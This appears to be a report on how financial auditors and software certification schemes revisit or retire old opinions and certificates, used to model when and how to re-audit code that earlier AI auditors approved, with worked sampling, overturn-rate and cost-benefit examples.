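Companies that left Andersen partway through an audit could file unaudited accounts by the normal deadline, with a prominent warning on the cover, and audited ones within 60 days. For companies whose financial year ended on 31 December 2001, the two deadlines were 1 April and 31 May. The SEC did not offer this option to companies selling shares to the public for the first time, whose investors often had no earlier audited accounts to rely on.

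A company that includes an old audit report in a new filing normally needs the auditor to sign it again. If a company could not get a new signature from Andersen after reasonable efforts, the SEC let it file a copy of the old report, labelled as a copy. The company could also leave out Andersen's written consent if it told investors how the missing consent limited their chances of recovering money.

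In June a jury convicted Andersen, and the SEC (2002) announced that the firm would stop auditing public companies by 31 August. The emergency measures stayed in place. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.)

Andersen's opinions therefore remained in use after the firm stopped auditing. This is little evidence of their quality, because the SEC had not re-audited a sample of them or tried to estimate how many errors the firm missed. The SEC was trying to keep financial information flowing while thousands of companies looked for new auditors.

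### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a much smaller firm, with a single audit partner, and the case against it was about the audits themselves. On 3 May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner with failing to follow PCAOB standards in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In that period, 369 clients used the firm's work in their filings, and at least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that did not meet the standards.

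Staff at BF Borgers copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates, and presented them as the record of the new one. The papers described planning meetings that never took place. The firm also skipped the engagement quality review, in which a second qualified person checks an audit before the firm signs. At least 1,625 filings and disclosures lacked this review, according to the SEC order as quoted in King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay a total of $14 million and to permanently stop auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

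The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), issued the same day, explained the consequences for clients. Annual reports filed from then on could not include a BF Borgers opinion, and a new auditor had to audit every year presented in them. Annual reports show earlier years for comparison, so a company that filed its 2024 accounts alongside those for 2023 needed a new auditor to audit both years. Companies waiting for approval to sell securities needed new audits before they could go ahead.

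Companies did not have to amend filings from before 3 May just because of the order, though they had to consider whether the poor audits had left errors that needed correcting. A company's 2021 accounts might never get a second audit if no new filing presented them.

| | Arthur Andersen | BF Borgers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the SEC's action | Criminal charge over destroyed documents | Sham audits and false audit reports |
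| Old opinions in old filings | Unaffected | Could stay, but companies had to consider whether to correct the filings |
| Old opinions in new filings | Allowed, even as copies | Not allowed |
| Years needing a new audit | Only the unfinished one, if the company left | Every year presented in a new filing |
| Extra time | 60 days to replace unaudited accounts | 30 days instead of 5 for late quarterly reports |

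Unlike the staff statement, the ban on BF Borgers had legal force of its own, and it sent the firm's clients rushing to find new auditors. The SEC (2024) acknowledged on 20 May that there was "a finite number of qualified replacement accountants". It gave clients that had asked for more time up to 30 days after the due date to file their next quarterly report, so a report due on 15 May could be filed as late as 14 June. A company that dismissed BF Borgers still had only four business days to announce it. In the second quarter of 2024, 149 clients left the firm, and 47 other firms each took on between one and 14 of them, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* (2024).

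In both cases the SEC was strictest about new uses of an opinion, especially in sales of securities to the public. It was much more lenient about opinions already in old filings, even when it had good evidence that the auditor had done almost no work.

### How often a new auditor finds old errors

Companies correct their past accounts more often after changing auditor, as we would expect if new auditors are better at finding errors or just take a new look at the accounts. The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) looks at "Big R" restatements, the serious corrections that companies announce under Item 4.02. About 3% of companies made one each year from 2005 to 2024. On average, 29% of those companies had changed auditor in the preceding year, compared with 11% of all companies.

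We can use these figures to estimate how likely a restatement is after a change of auditor. Out of 1,000 companies, about 30 restate in a year and 110 have recently changed auditor. Roughly 9 companies are in both groups. So about 8% of the companies with a new auditor restate (9 out of 110), compared with 2.4% of the others (21 out of 890). These rates are approximate because they combine averages over 20 years, but the first is more than three times the second.

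Better detection is only one possible reason why a restatement might follow a change of auditor. The old auditor may have resigned because it had already found a problem. A new finance director may replace the auditor and correct the accounts at the same time. Companies in trouble probably change auditors more often and make more errors. A new auditor also has to learn the business from scratch and has no past judgements to defend, so it might find more errors even if it were no more skilled than the old one. The PCAOB figures don't separate these explanations.

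The 8% figure is also not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 110 companies had errors to find. Companies that had not changed auditor in the year before made 71% of the restatements, so errors often come to light without a new audit firm.

One way to better estimate the effect of a new auditor is to look at companies that were forced to change. The ban on BF Borgers made all of its remaining clients find a new firm at once, whatever state their accounts were in. Jenkins (2025) relays figures showing that US companies made 479 restatements in 2024, up from 434 in 2023, and that former BF Borgers clients made 41 of the 479. If each of the 41 came from a different company, and all of those companies were among the 369 clients in the SEC's order, about 11% of those clients restated that year.

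This is still not a clean measurement. The clients of a very cheap or careless auditor may not be typical, the scandal made everyone look harder, and some of the 41 restatements may have come before the ban. The comparison is also between an ordinary audit and almost no audit, so we can learn little from it about replacing a competent auditor with a slightly better one. Andersen's clients are a better group for studying that question, because they also had to change auditors and Andersen had done real audits.

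At least 75% of the filings relied on defective work, but perhaps only 11% of the clients restated their accounts within the year. Some companies may have restated later or stopped filing, but much of the difference is probably because the accounts were right, or close enough, even though nobody had checked them properly. If 11% of the accounts had errors that needed correcting, the firm's opinions on the other 89% were correct, though worthless as assurance.

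Counts of restatements also depend on how regulators interpret the accounting rules. Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements* links BF Borgers and another firm, Marcum, to more than 200 restated annual reports over four years. It also describes a surge of restatements in 2021, after regulators issued guidance affecting blank-check companies, which raise money to buy a business they have not yet chosen. Those companies had to correct their accounts because of how regulators read the rules, so a better audit by the old methods would not have prevented the restatements. The PCAOB's figures mostly leave these cases out. Comparisons between two AI auditors have the same problem if the definition of a serious flaw changed in between, as it did at curl.

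### What carries over to AI auditors

Several of these rules would work well for AI sign-offs. AS 2905 makes somebody responsible for telling the people who rely on a report that it has been withdrawn. An AI model can't do this, so the duty has to fall on the organisation that issued the sign-off, which needs a list of who received it. When financial auditors don't know who the readers are, they can fall back on a regulator and a public filing system. Most AI sign-offs have no such channel, so a customer who isn't on the list probably won't hear about the withdrawal.

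The materiality test also applies to AI audits, and so does the practice of announcing, before the full extent of the damage is known, that nobody should rely on a report.

The rule on reaudits is also useful for AI audits. A new model that re-audits old code can use the old model's logs and tests to plan its work, but its sign-off should rest on evidence that the new audit gathered or checked. One named auditor should be responsible for the result. Otherwise an organisation could add a newer model's quick check to an old report and present it as a new audit, even though most of the confidence still comes from the old report.

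The reasons for revisiting a financial audit are the part of this practice that applies least to AI auditors. US regulators acted against Andersen because of a criminal charge and against BF Borgers because it had not done the work. The PCAOB standards apply when new facts emerge or an auditor has broken the rules of the time. In none of these cases is a stronger auditor a reason to doubt old opinions, so a firm whose methods were normal in 2023 never has to revisit its 2023 opinions just because methods have improved.

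This is tolerable in finance partly because accounts go out of date. Each year's audit tests some of the same balances again, and few investors in 2026 base decisions on the accounts for 2016. Audit methods have also improved slowly, so last year's auditor was probably about as good as this year's. But code that AI has audited can stay in use for much longer, as the decades-old bugs in Firefox show, and AI auditors are improving quickly, as the gains on Anthropic's logic-bug test show.

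A large audit firm also employs many teams, whose mistakes differ to some extent, so one bad Andersen audit was limited evidence about another Andersen audit in a different city. BF Borgers is a closer comparison for an AI auditor because it used the same faulty method in most of its work. When one model with one harness has approved a thousand programs, a blind spot affects all thousand approvals, even if nobody behaved badly.

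### AI tools inside financial audits

Audit firms now use AI themselves, for instance to read contracts or pick out unusual transactions, so a weak tool could undermine many audit opinions at once. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published a review of how the country's six largest firms approve automated tools, including ones that use AI. It found that the firms tracked how often staff used the tools, largely to manage licences, but did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality.

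A firm in that position could list the audits in which staff had used a tool but could not tell how many errors the tool had missed. If a newer version then found a serious error that the old one had missed, the firm would know which opinions to worry about but not how much to worry about them.

In the United States, QC 1000 will cover audit firms' technology as well as their people. From 15 December, a firm that discovers a fault in one of its tools will have to check whether the audits that used it still have enough evidence. If human auditors tested the same figures independently, the opinion may need no further work. If the tool was the only check, the new AS 2901 requires the firm to get the missing evidence or stop people from relying on its report. A tool that worked as intended but was weaker than its successor would probably not count as faulty.

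## How software certificates expire and are renewed

Financial auditors revisit an old opinion when new facts come to light. Bodies that certify software set more of the rules in advance, so a certificate's holder knows when it will expire and which events call for a new check. They use four main designs, often in combination:

| Design | Main example | What calls for a new check |
| --- | --- | --- |
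| Fixed lifetime | Common Criteria and EUCC | An expiry date, usually five years after issue |
| Periodic surveillance | ISO/IEC 27001 | The calendar, with an audit every year |
| Renewal after change | Common Criteria and EUCC | A new version of the product |
| Withdrawal when the standard moves on | FIPS 140-2 | A new edition of the standard |

This list does not include a better auditor. The closest equivalent is re-assessment, a Common Criteria procedure in which a laboratory tests an unchanged product against current attacks.

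### Certificates with an expiry date

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The developer writes a security target, which describes what the product should protect and against which threats. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document, then a certification body reviews the evaluation and issues the certificate. The EU now has its own version, EUCC, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024).

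Common Criteria certificates once had no expiry date. *Certificate validity* (2021), from the standard's development board (CCDB), explains that countries recognising each other's certificates have limited their validity since June 2019, normally to five years. The board considers certificates "technically valid" only when issued, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop. It chose five years as a compromise between the needs of certifiers and businesses, and it leaves users to decide whether a certified product is still safe enough for them. Certificates under the EU's scheme, EUCC, also last at most five years, unless a national authority approves a longer period.

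Buyers easily miss that a certificate describes a product only at the time it was assessed, according to Zorz (2026) in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. PSA Certified, a scheme for chips and connected devices, avoids the problem by setting no expiry date. It warns readers that confidence in a certificate declines over time and recommends that holders consider renewing every year.

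Five years is too long for a certificate to remain valid if the evaluation depended on an AI auditor. On Anthropic's logic-bug test, the detection rate rose from 5% to 71% in about fourteen months. A five-year certificate based on the weaker model's work would still have almost four years left when the stronger model appeared. If a scheme issues five-year certificates at a steady pace, those in force have an average of two and a half years left whenever a better auditor appears.

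Shorter lifetimes are practical only if renewal takes little effort. Website certificates, which confirm that a site controls its domain name, can last at most 200 days if issued since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Software can check control of a domain and install a new certificate automatically. An AI re-audit also takes little effort to run, but people have to check its findings. If the same old auditor does the renewal, the certificate's expiry date is extended with hardly any new evidence.

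### When the product changes

The holder of an EUCC certificate promises that the products it sells are strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined. To keep the certificate for a new version, the holder sends the certification body an analysis of the changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a change as minor if it doesn't harm the assurance and major if it may. The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) adds practical examples.

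After a minor change, the old certificate covers the new version and the certification body publishes a short report. This process is called maintenance. After a major change, the laboratory has to do a re-evaluation, examining the new version but reusing old results that still apply.

Maintenance tells a buyer nothing about new attacks. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) states that it considers only the effect of changes to the product, and that assurance against newly discovered attacks requires a re-evaluation or re-assessment. A company could therefore release a "maintained" version in 2026 whose resistance to attack nobody has tested since 2024. (A 2024 edition has replaced the board's 2021 text, and CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) bases Sweden's procedures on it.)

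The EU rules count a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability as major. This is reasonable because a patch can fail or introduce a new flaw, but it makes fixing flaws expensive. If curl had held an EUCC certificate covering the affected code, each of its three security releases between June and October 2026 would probably have needed a re-evaluation.

EUCC partly solves the problem of patching a certified product. If the original certification included a procedure for patches, the certificate holder can release a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product, but must submit the fix to the laboratory within five working days. Without such an arrangement, companies would have to choose between fixing the many flaws that AI tools find and keeping their products certified.

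An organisation that renews certificates only when code changes would never revisit an old sign-off on an unchanged program, even if a new auditor were ten times better at finding flaws.

### Testing an unchanged product against new attacks

A re-assessment starts from the opposite situation, in which the product is the same but the attacks have changed. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The holder asks the certification body for a re-assessment. Under EUCC, the holder can do so because the certificate expires within nine months, or at any time to reconfirm the product's resistance to current attacks.
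2. The laboratory goes back to the potential vulnerabilities it listed in the original evaluation and works out how difficult each would be to exploit now. It may repeat penetration tests, in which its staff try to break in.
3. It looks for attack methods and vulnerabilities that it didn't consider the first time, using public sources and, at higher levels of assurance, the product's design documents and other evidence.
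4. It decides whether the product still reaches the level of resistance on its certificate.

The second step matters because Common Criteria allows a vulnerability to remain in a product if the attackers the product must resist lack the means to exploit it. The Common Evaluation Methodology, the standard's handbook for laboratories, scores each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs.

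Suppose exploiting a flaw in a product takes an expert (6 points) up to two months (7 points) and requires moderately difficult access to the product (4 points), for a total of 17. At the third of the five levels of vulnerability testing, a product has to resist attacks that score below 14, so this one can pass despite the flaw. If an AI tool later lets a merely proficient person (3 points) carry out the attack within a week (1 point), the total falls to 8. The product then fails at every level, though nobody has changed it or found a new flaw.

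The consequences of a re-assessment depend on the scheme:

| Result | Common Criteria rules of 2021 | EUCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Validity extended, normally by five years, if the holder publishes the report | Certificate confirmed, or replaced by one that lasts longer |
| Fail | If the holder publishes the report, the certificate keeps its date but the lower level becomes public. Otherwise the certificate goes to the archive | Certificate withdrawn, possibly with a new one for a different scope |

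EUCC is stricter, because under the 2021 rules a product could fail and keep its certificate.

### How close re-assessment comes to a stronger audit

Re-assessment is the closest existing procedure to re-auditing old code with a better AI, because evaluators search the same product again, against the same security target, using newer knowledge. The result can end a certificate even if nobody shows that the original laboratory made a mistake.

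The Common Criteria rules of 2021 and EUCC have the laboratory that did the first evaluation reassess the product. This saves money because its staff already know the product, and it works reasonably well if they have kept up with new attacks, but it works badly if the laboratory was poor at finding flaws in the first place. An AI equivalent would be to give the old model a list of recent attacks and ask it to repeat its audit. The model might find some of the flaws those attacks exploit, but it would probably still miss the kinds of flaw it was bad at finding before.

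A re-assessment reuses old results on the assumption that the original evaluation was sound for its time, so the laboratory concentrates on vulnerability testing and repeats little of the other work. If a stronger AI auditor shows that an older one had a low detection rate, that assumption fails, and only the old tests and recorded attacks are worth reusing.

The holder also has little reason to ask for a re-assessment that it might fail, at least until the certificate is about to expire. Customers, who bear much of the risk, have no right to demand one. An EUCC certification body can open a review for "other justified reasons". A large improvement in auditing tools might qualify, but the regulation doesn't mention such improvements.

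The official methods change slowly too. EUCC laboratories must follow a list of state-of-the-art documents, for example on rating attacks against smart cards. The Commission updated the list in December 2025, and the new versions apply to re-assessments that start after the update took effect. Laboratories can use newer tools before an update requires them, but a scheme that waited for a legal amendment to require them could fall several generations of AI models behind.

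### Spot checks and faulty laboratories

EUCC relies only partly on certificate holders to come forward. Each year, national authorities must also check a sample of at least 4% of certificates. They choose the sample according to risk, considering the type of product, its assurance level, and who evaluated and certified it. At an authority's request, the certification body then reviews the sampled product using the re-assessment procedure.

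If the authority checked a random sample of exactly 4% of certificates a year, each certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked during its five-year life (1 − 0.96⁵). That is too low to protect the buyer of any one product, but the checks could show that a particular laboratory's certificates fail unusually often. A scheme for AI sign-offs could similarly sample by model and harness.

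If a laboratory has broken the rules, the national authority identifies the certificates that may be affected, notifies their holders and orders new evaluations where necessary. Unlike in an ordinary re-assessment, another laboratory can do the work if it is better placed. The certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate. This is a sensible model for dealing with a discredited AI auditor, but it applies only if the laboratory failed in its duties and, as in financial auditing, using methods that were normal at the time does not count as a failure.

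A certification body can also suspend a certificate while the holder deals with a problem, usually for up to 42 days and never for more than a year in total. The certificate stays formally valid, but the holder has to tell buyers about the suspension and publish the reasons, apart from sensitive details. Suspending a certificate is much like marking an AI sign-off as disputed.

### Yearly audits and reports on the past

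An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, including how it assesses risks and controls access to data. The certificate lasts three years. After a full initial audit, the auditor returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, then does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

Because auditors visit every year, they can notice new circumstances much sooner than under a five-year certificate. However, a surveillance audit covers only part of the system and checks that the organisation still follows its procedures. Auditors don't search old code again for flaws. The standard requires organisations to reassess their risks at planned intervals and after significant changes. A certified company could decide that a much stronger AI auditor counts as such a change, but nobody will necessarily make it do so.

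A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, the procedures it uses to protect its systems and customers' data. The common Type 2 report gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a past period, often between three and twelve months. It has no expiry date because it doesn't cover anything after that period, but customers often want a report from the past year. To cover the time since the period ended, the company's management may supply a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor doesn't vouch for it.

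A SOC 2 report states the period it covers, but a new report covers a new period instead of correcting the old one. The report concerns whether the company followed a process. Suppose a company requires a reviewer to approve each code change, and an AI did so every time. If a stronger AI later finds serious flaws in 50 of those changes, the SOC 2 report could still be accurate, because the reviews took place as described. Measuring how many flaws the reviewer catches requires a separate test.

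### When the standard moves on

FIPS 140-2 was a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and handles keys. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019. On 21 September 2026, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

In *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, NIST, the US standards institute that helps run the programme, supports buying and using historical modules for existing systems. But federal agencies should not include them in new procurements, according to programme guidance quoted in Corsec's *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3*. So an agency can keep an old system running but should choose another module for a new one. US regulators treated BF Borgers' old audit opinions similarly, with stricter rules for new uses than for existing ones.

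A certificate's move to historical status is weak evidence about the quality of the module. NIST describes few major technical changes between the two standards, so a module was no more dangerous on 22 September than two days earlier. Its certificate became historical because it was issued under the older edition of the standard, even if the laboratory had done excellent work.

Many replacements were also not ready by the deadline. In July 2026, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US government use, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It let cloud providers switch to a module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep their historical module, or adopt a new module before its certification was complete, and it declined to recommend any of the three. Providers that chose either of the last two options had to record the choice as an open vulnerability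 and manage the risk.

Certification can take longer than a generation of AI auditors lasts. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, reports that version 3.5 of the encryption library OpenSSL came out in April 2025, but its cryptographic module wasn't certified until November 2026, about 19 months later. Even then, users of a product with OpenSSL built in have to wait for the manufacturer to release a version that uses the certified module. New certificates last about five years. For example, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists the module for the programming language Go as active until 12 November 2031.

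A Common Criteria certificate can remain valid after its holder has lost the option to have it re-assessed. Under the transition policy on the Common Criteria website, holders of certificates based on the older version 3.1 can start maintenance, re-evaluation or re-assessment only within two years of the initial certification. A version 3.1 certificate issued in March 2024 may be valid until 2029, but under this policy its holder has been unable to start a re-assessment since March 2026.

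For an organisation copying this design, the distinction between existing and new uses is more helpful than retiring every sign-off from an old model when a new one comes out. A company might let an old sign-off stand for an internal tool while it waits for a re-audit, but refuse to rely on it when the same code goes into a new product. If it retired every old sign-off, it would never finish re-auditing, because major developers release models every few weeks. It would also throw out good evidence, since a newer model isn't always a better auditor.

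### Have certifiers responded to AI?

If certification bodies changed these renewal rules in 2026 because AI finds flaws faster, the changes have attracted little attention. EUCC's definitions of minor and major changes and its new re-assessment rules come from the December 2025 amendment, which gives other reasons for them and doesn't mention AI. The FIPS deadline predates the current AI models by years.

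Government advice has changed faster than certification. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulation of a company network without human help, although its designers had not planted a route for an attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the country's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice puts the responsibility on the users of certified products, as the Common Criteria board does. It doesn't cancel any certificate or require a laboratory to retest anything.

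### How browsers retired Symantec's certificates

All these schemes deal with certificates one at a time or by the edition of a standard. In 2017 and 2018, web browsers had to retire a huge number of certificates from one doubtful issuer, which is closer to the problem a discredited AI auditor would create.

When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate confirming that an encryption key belongs to the site's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Google estimated that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015.

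In March 2017 Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, announced that an investigation of 127 suspicious certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec had let partner companies check applicants without supervising them properly. Symantec replied that Google was exaggerating and that only the 127 were wrong. Nobody had shown that each of the 30,000 was false, but browser makers could no longer rely on the checks behind them.

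Google first proposed to reduce the accepted lifetime of Symantec certificates in steps. After months of public discussion, it settled on a different plan, based mainly on the date of issue:

| Date | Change in Chrome |
| --- | --- |
| 1 December 2017 | New certificates had to come from the systems of another authority, DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business |
| 17 April 2018 (Chrome 66) | Chrome rejected Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
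| 16 October 2018 (Chrome 70) | Chrome began rejecting all the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems |

Chrome first rejected the Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when it began requiring Symantec to enter new certificates in public logs, where anyone could look for mistakes. These certificates were the oldest and also had the least public evidence behind them. The equivalent for AI sign-offs would be to start with those that have the poorest records, which may not be the oldest.

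The staged deadlines gave website owners time to replace their certificates, which DigiCert did free of charge. In February 2018 the security engineer Arkadiy Tetelman scanned the million most popular sites and found about 11,500 that would stop working properly in Chrome in April and about 91,600 more in October. By October, Mozilla still counted more than 1% of the top million, or over 10,000 sites, with certificates that were about to lose trust. The two counts used different methods, but they suggest that most of the affected sites had switched in time. The April deadline affected far fewer sites than the October one, so it also served as a warning to the remaining owners.

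The delay had drawbacks. Browsers kept trusting certificates with doubtful checks behind them for 13 months after Google's announcement in some cases, and almost 19 in others. Many owners had to replace certificates that had nothing wrong with them. Some had to do it twice, because replacements that Symantec issued from its old systems in autumn 2017 would stop working in Chrome a year later. Mozilla had planned for Firefox to reject the remaining certificates in October 2018, but postponed this until December because so many site owners had not yet replaced theirs.

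Phasing out the old certificates would have been easier if they had had shorter lifetimes. Website certificates could last up to 39 months in 2016, so without intervention some of the oldest group would have stayed valid until the summer of 2019. Under the current limit of 200 days, a browser could stop accepting new certificates from an issuer and wait less than seven months for the old ones to expire.

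Retiring AI sign-offs in stages would be harder than retiring certificates. A site owner can usually prove control of a domain in minutes, and the new certificate is as good as any other. A re-audit can reveal serious flaws that take weeks to fix, and even a clean result leaves some chance that a flaw remains. An organisation would have to allow time for repairs as well as re-audits.

Browser makers could wait in Symantec's case because nobody had shown that attackers were using its certificates. In 2011, by contrast, hackers had broken into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and somebody had used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. The major browsers withdrew trust from DigiNotar within days, and the Dutch government had to quickly find replacement certificates for its own websites.

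## Deciding what to re-audit, when and how

Browser makers eventually rejected every certificate from Symantec's old systems, but few organisations can afford to re-audit everything that a weak AI auditor passed. A small random sample can show how bad the problem is and where to look first. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the old sign-offs by auditor (model and harness), scope and date, and note where each item is still in use. Drop anything that nobody uses.
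2. Draw a random sample from the list and have the new auditor examine it.
3. Have someone else confirm the serious findings, and count the sign-offs they overturn. The share of the sample is the overturn rate.
4. Work out a new detection rate for the old auditor on each kind of flaw.
5. Rank the remaining sign-offs by how much harm a flaw could do and how exposed the item is. Re-audit from the top for as long as the benefit exceeds the cost.

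The first step is quick if each sign-off came with the minimum record described earlier. Sign-offs with no record of the auditor should form a separate group.

Starting with the components that worry a team most may be sensible for safety, but it gives too high an estimate of the overturn rate for the whole archive. For the same reason, the component whose flaw set off the review shouldn't count towards the sample.

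As in any comparison of two auditors, the new one should get the code as it stood before anyone repaired the old one's findings.

### A sample of 60 from 1,000

Suppose one AI auditor approved 1,000 software components. The organisation re-audits 60 of them at random and confirms serious flaws in 9, so the overturn rate is 15%. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 26%, which means about 80 to 260 of the 1,000 components have serious flaws. A sample of 240 with the same overturn rate would narrow the interval to about 11% to 20%, but would require four times as many re-audits. The extra work is seldom worth it at this stage, because the uncertainty in the overturn rate is much smaller than the variation between components in how much harm a flaw could do.

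If the sample had produced no reversals, the organisation still couldn't conclude that the archive was sound. With a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no reversals about one time in 20. So the archive could still have as many as 50 components with serious flaws that the new auditor can find.

These intervals assume the reversals are independent. If all nine come from one faulty function that developers copied into nine components, the organisation has learned about only one mistake and should search the archive for other copies before drawing conclusions about the auditor.

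The new auditor also misses flaws, so 15% underestimates the share of sign-offs that are wrong. If it finds 70% of the flaws that the old auditor missed, the sample contained about 13 flawed components and the true share is about 21%. If it finds half of them, the share is 30%. Its benchmark score will probably overstate how many of these flaws it can find, because flaws that the old auditor missed tend to be harder than average and both auditors may miss the same kinds.

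Whether a 15% reversal rate is bad news depends on what the organisation expected. In the running example, a clean report leaves a 25% chance of a serious flaw. A new auditor that finds 70% of those flaws should overturn 10 or 11 sign-offs in a sample of 60, so 9 reversals are no reason to think worse of the old auditor. If the old auditor's detection rate had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected number would have been about 16. But a company that had treated every clean report as proof of safety would have to change its plans after either 9 or 16 reversals.

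It also helps to run the old auditor again on the same 60 components, if it is still available. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that a single run of the company's first auditing tool found only about half the bugs that several runs did. If a second run of the old auditor finds five of the nine flaws, much of the improvement comes from searching again, and a stronger model may not be worth a much higher price.

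### Why one discount for an "old model" is wrong

Having found a rate of 15%, an organisation might simply mark down all the old model's sign-offs by the same amount. Suppose, though, that 400 of the 1,000 components control what users are allowed to do, and that the sample splits like this:

| Kind of component | In the archive | In the sample | Reversals | Overturn rate | Expected in the archive |
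| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls permissions | 400 | 24 | 7 | 29% | 117 |
| Everything else | 600 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 33 |

If the organisation has capacity for 400 re-audits and picks components at random, it can expect to overturn about 60 sign-offs. If it re-audits the permission components instead, it can expect to overturn about 117. A flat discount hides this difference and makes people trust the sign-offs on permission components too much and the rest too little.

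The groups are small, so the rates are rough (15% to 49% for the first and 2% to 18% for the second). Even so, a split at least this lopsided towards permissions would happen by chance only about one time in 60. That figure is valid only if the organisation chose the groups before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 60 components will find one that looks striking.

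The overlap method described earlier also works separately for each kind of flaw. Suppose the new auditor finds 20 memory errors and 20 permission flaws, and the old one had reported 15 of the memory errors and 5 of the permission flaws. The old auditor's detection rates are then about 75% and 25%, so its past assurances about the two kinds of flaw would need different discounts.

Some archives contain scores instead of clean reports, such as a risk score for each contract, and a single correction often fails there too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), based on 14,882 calls to AI judges, separates three effects of replacing a judge. If the new judge is harsher or milder by a steady amount, the organisation can adjust the old scores. If items have changed places in the ranking, no general adjustment will restore the right order, and the organisation needs to score them again. If the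 new judge can no longer tell the items apart, its scores shouldn't be used. The paper recommends finding out which case applies by testing the new judge on a fixed set of items from the same field before it scores anything important. Knowing which judge is newer doesn't help, because a newer judge can be harsher or milder.

### Is a re-audit worth its cost?

A re-audit is worth doing if

overturn rate × chance that a flaw causes harm before the next audit × size of the harm > cost

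With an overturn rate of 0.15, a 2% chance of harm and a loss of $2 million, the expected saving is $6,000. An organisation should therefore re-audit such a component if doing so costs less than $6,000. Sampling error alone could put the true saving anywhere from about $3,200 to $10,400.

The overturn rate here should be the 15% that the new auditor found, uncorrected for what it missed, because a re-audit can't prevent harm from flaws it doesn't find. The corrected figure of 21% or more is the right one for deciding how far to trust a component that nobody re-audits.

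The cost of a re-audit includes the time people spend checking reports and repairing flaws. If an average repair costs $4,000, a 15% chance of needing one adds $600 to the expected cost. Slow repairs also reduce the benefit. If the next audit is a year away and a repair takes six months, half of the risk remains and the saving falls to about $3,000.

The same calculation ranks the components. Here are four invented ones, using the overturn rates from the sample:

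| Component | Overturn rate | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer login | 29% | 5% | $2 million | $29,000 |
| Public file converter | 6% | 10% | $1 million | $6,000 |
| Internal admin tool | 29% | 0.5% | $1 million | $1,450 |
| Internal report generator | 6% | 0.5% | $200,000 | $60 |

If a re-audit costs $2,000, only the login and the file converter justify one. The converter is much less likely than the admin tool to contain a flaw, but it ranks higher because anyone on the internet can send it a file. The chance of harm is the least certain number in the table because nobody can measure it for a single component. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

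Falling prices complicate the decision. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The pace differs a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3-fold on another.

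Suppose a re-audit needs $4,000 of computing and $1,000 of people's time, and would save $6,000 over the coming year. If computing costs fall 13-fold a year and harm is equally likely in every month, waiting has these effects:

| When to re-audit | Computing | People | Expected harm still avoidable | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | $4,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| In 3 months | $2,100 | $1,000 | $4,500 | $1,400 |
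| In 6 months | $1,100 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $900 |

A short wait is slightly better here, but it would be a mistake for the customer login, where the expected harm is almost $2,500 a month. Waiting also makes little sense when most of the cost is people's time, whose price isn't falling 13-fold a year. Attackers benefit from the same price cuts, so the chance of harm may rise during the wait. Cheaper computing mainly helps with components near the bottom of the ranking, many of which will become worth re-auditing within a year or two.

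### What should set off a re-audit

A re-audit can follow a new model, a change in the code, a reversal elsewhere or a fixed date. Each of these catches flaws that the others miss:

| Trigger | What it is good at catching | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | Old flaws that earlier auditors couldn't find | Flaws that developers add between releases |
| Code change | New flaws, soon after they appear | Flaws in code that nobody touches |
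| Reversal elsewhere | Copies and close relatives of a known flaw | Unrelated flaws |
| Fixed date | Changes that nobody noticed | Anything urgent that comes up between dates |

Mozilla re-audits mainly when new models become available. Its engineers consider swapping models trivial once the surrounding system exists. They had built theirs early, so they could use Mythos Preview as soon as they got access. In May 2026 they were still directing most scans at particular files and functions, but planned to start scanning changes as developers submit them.

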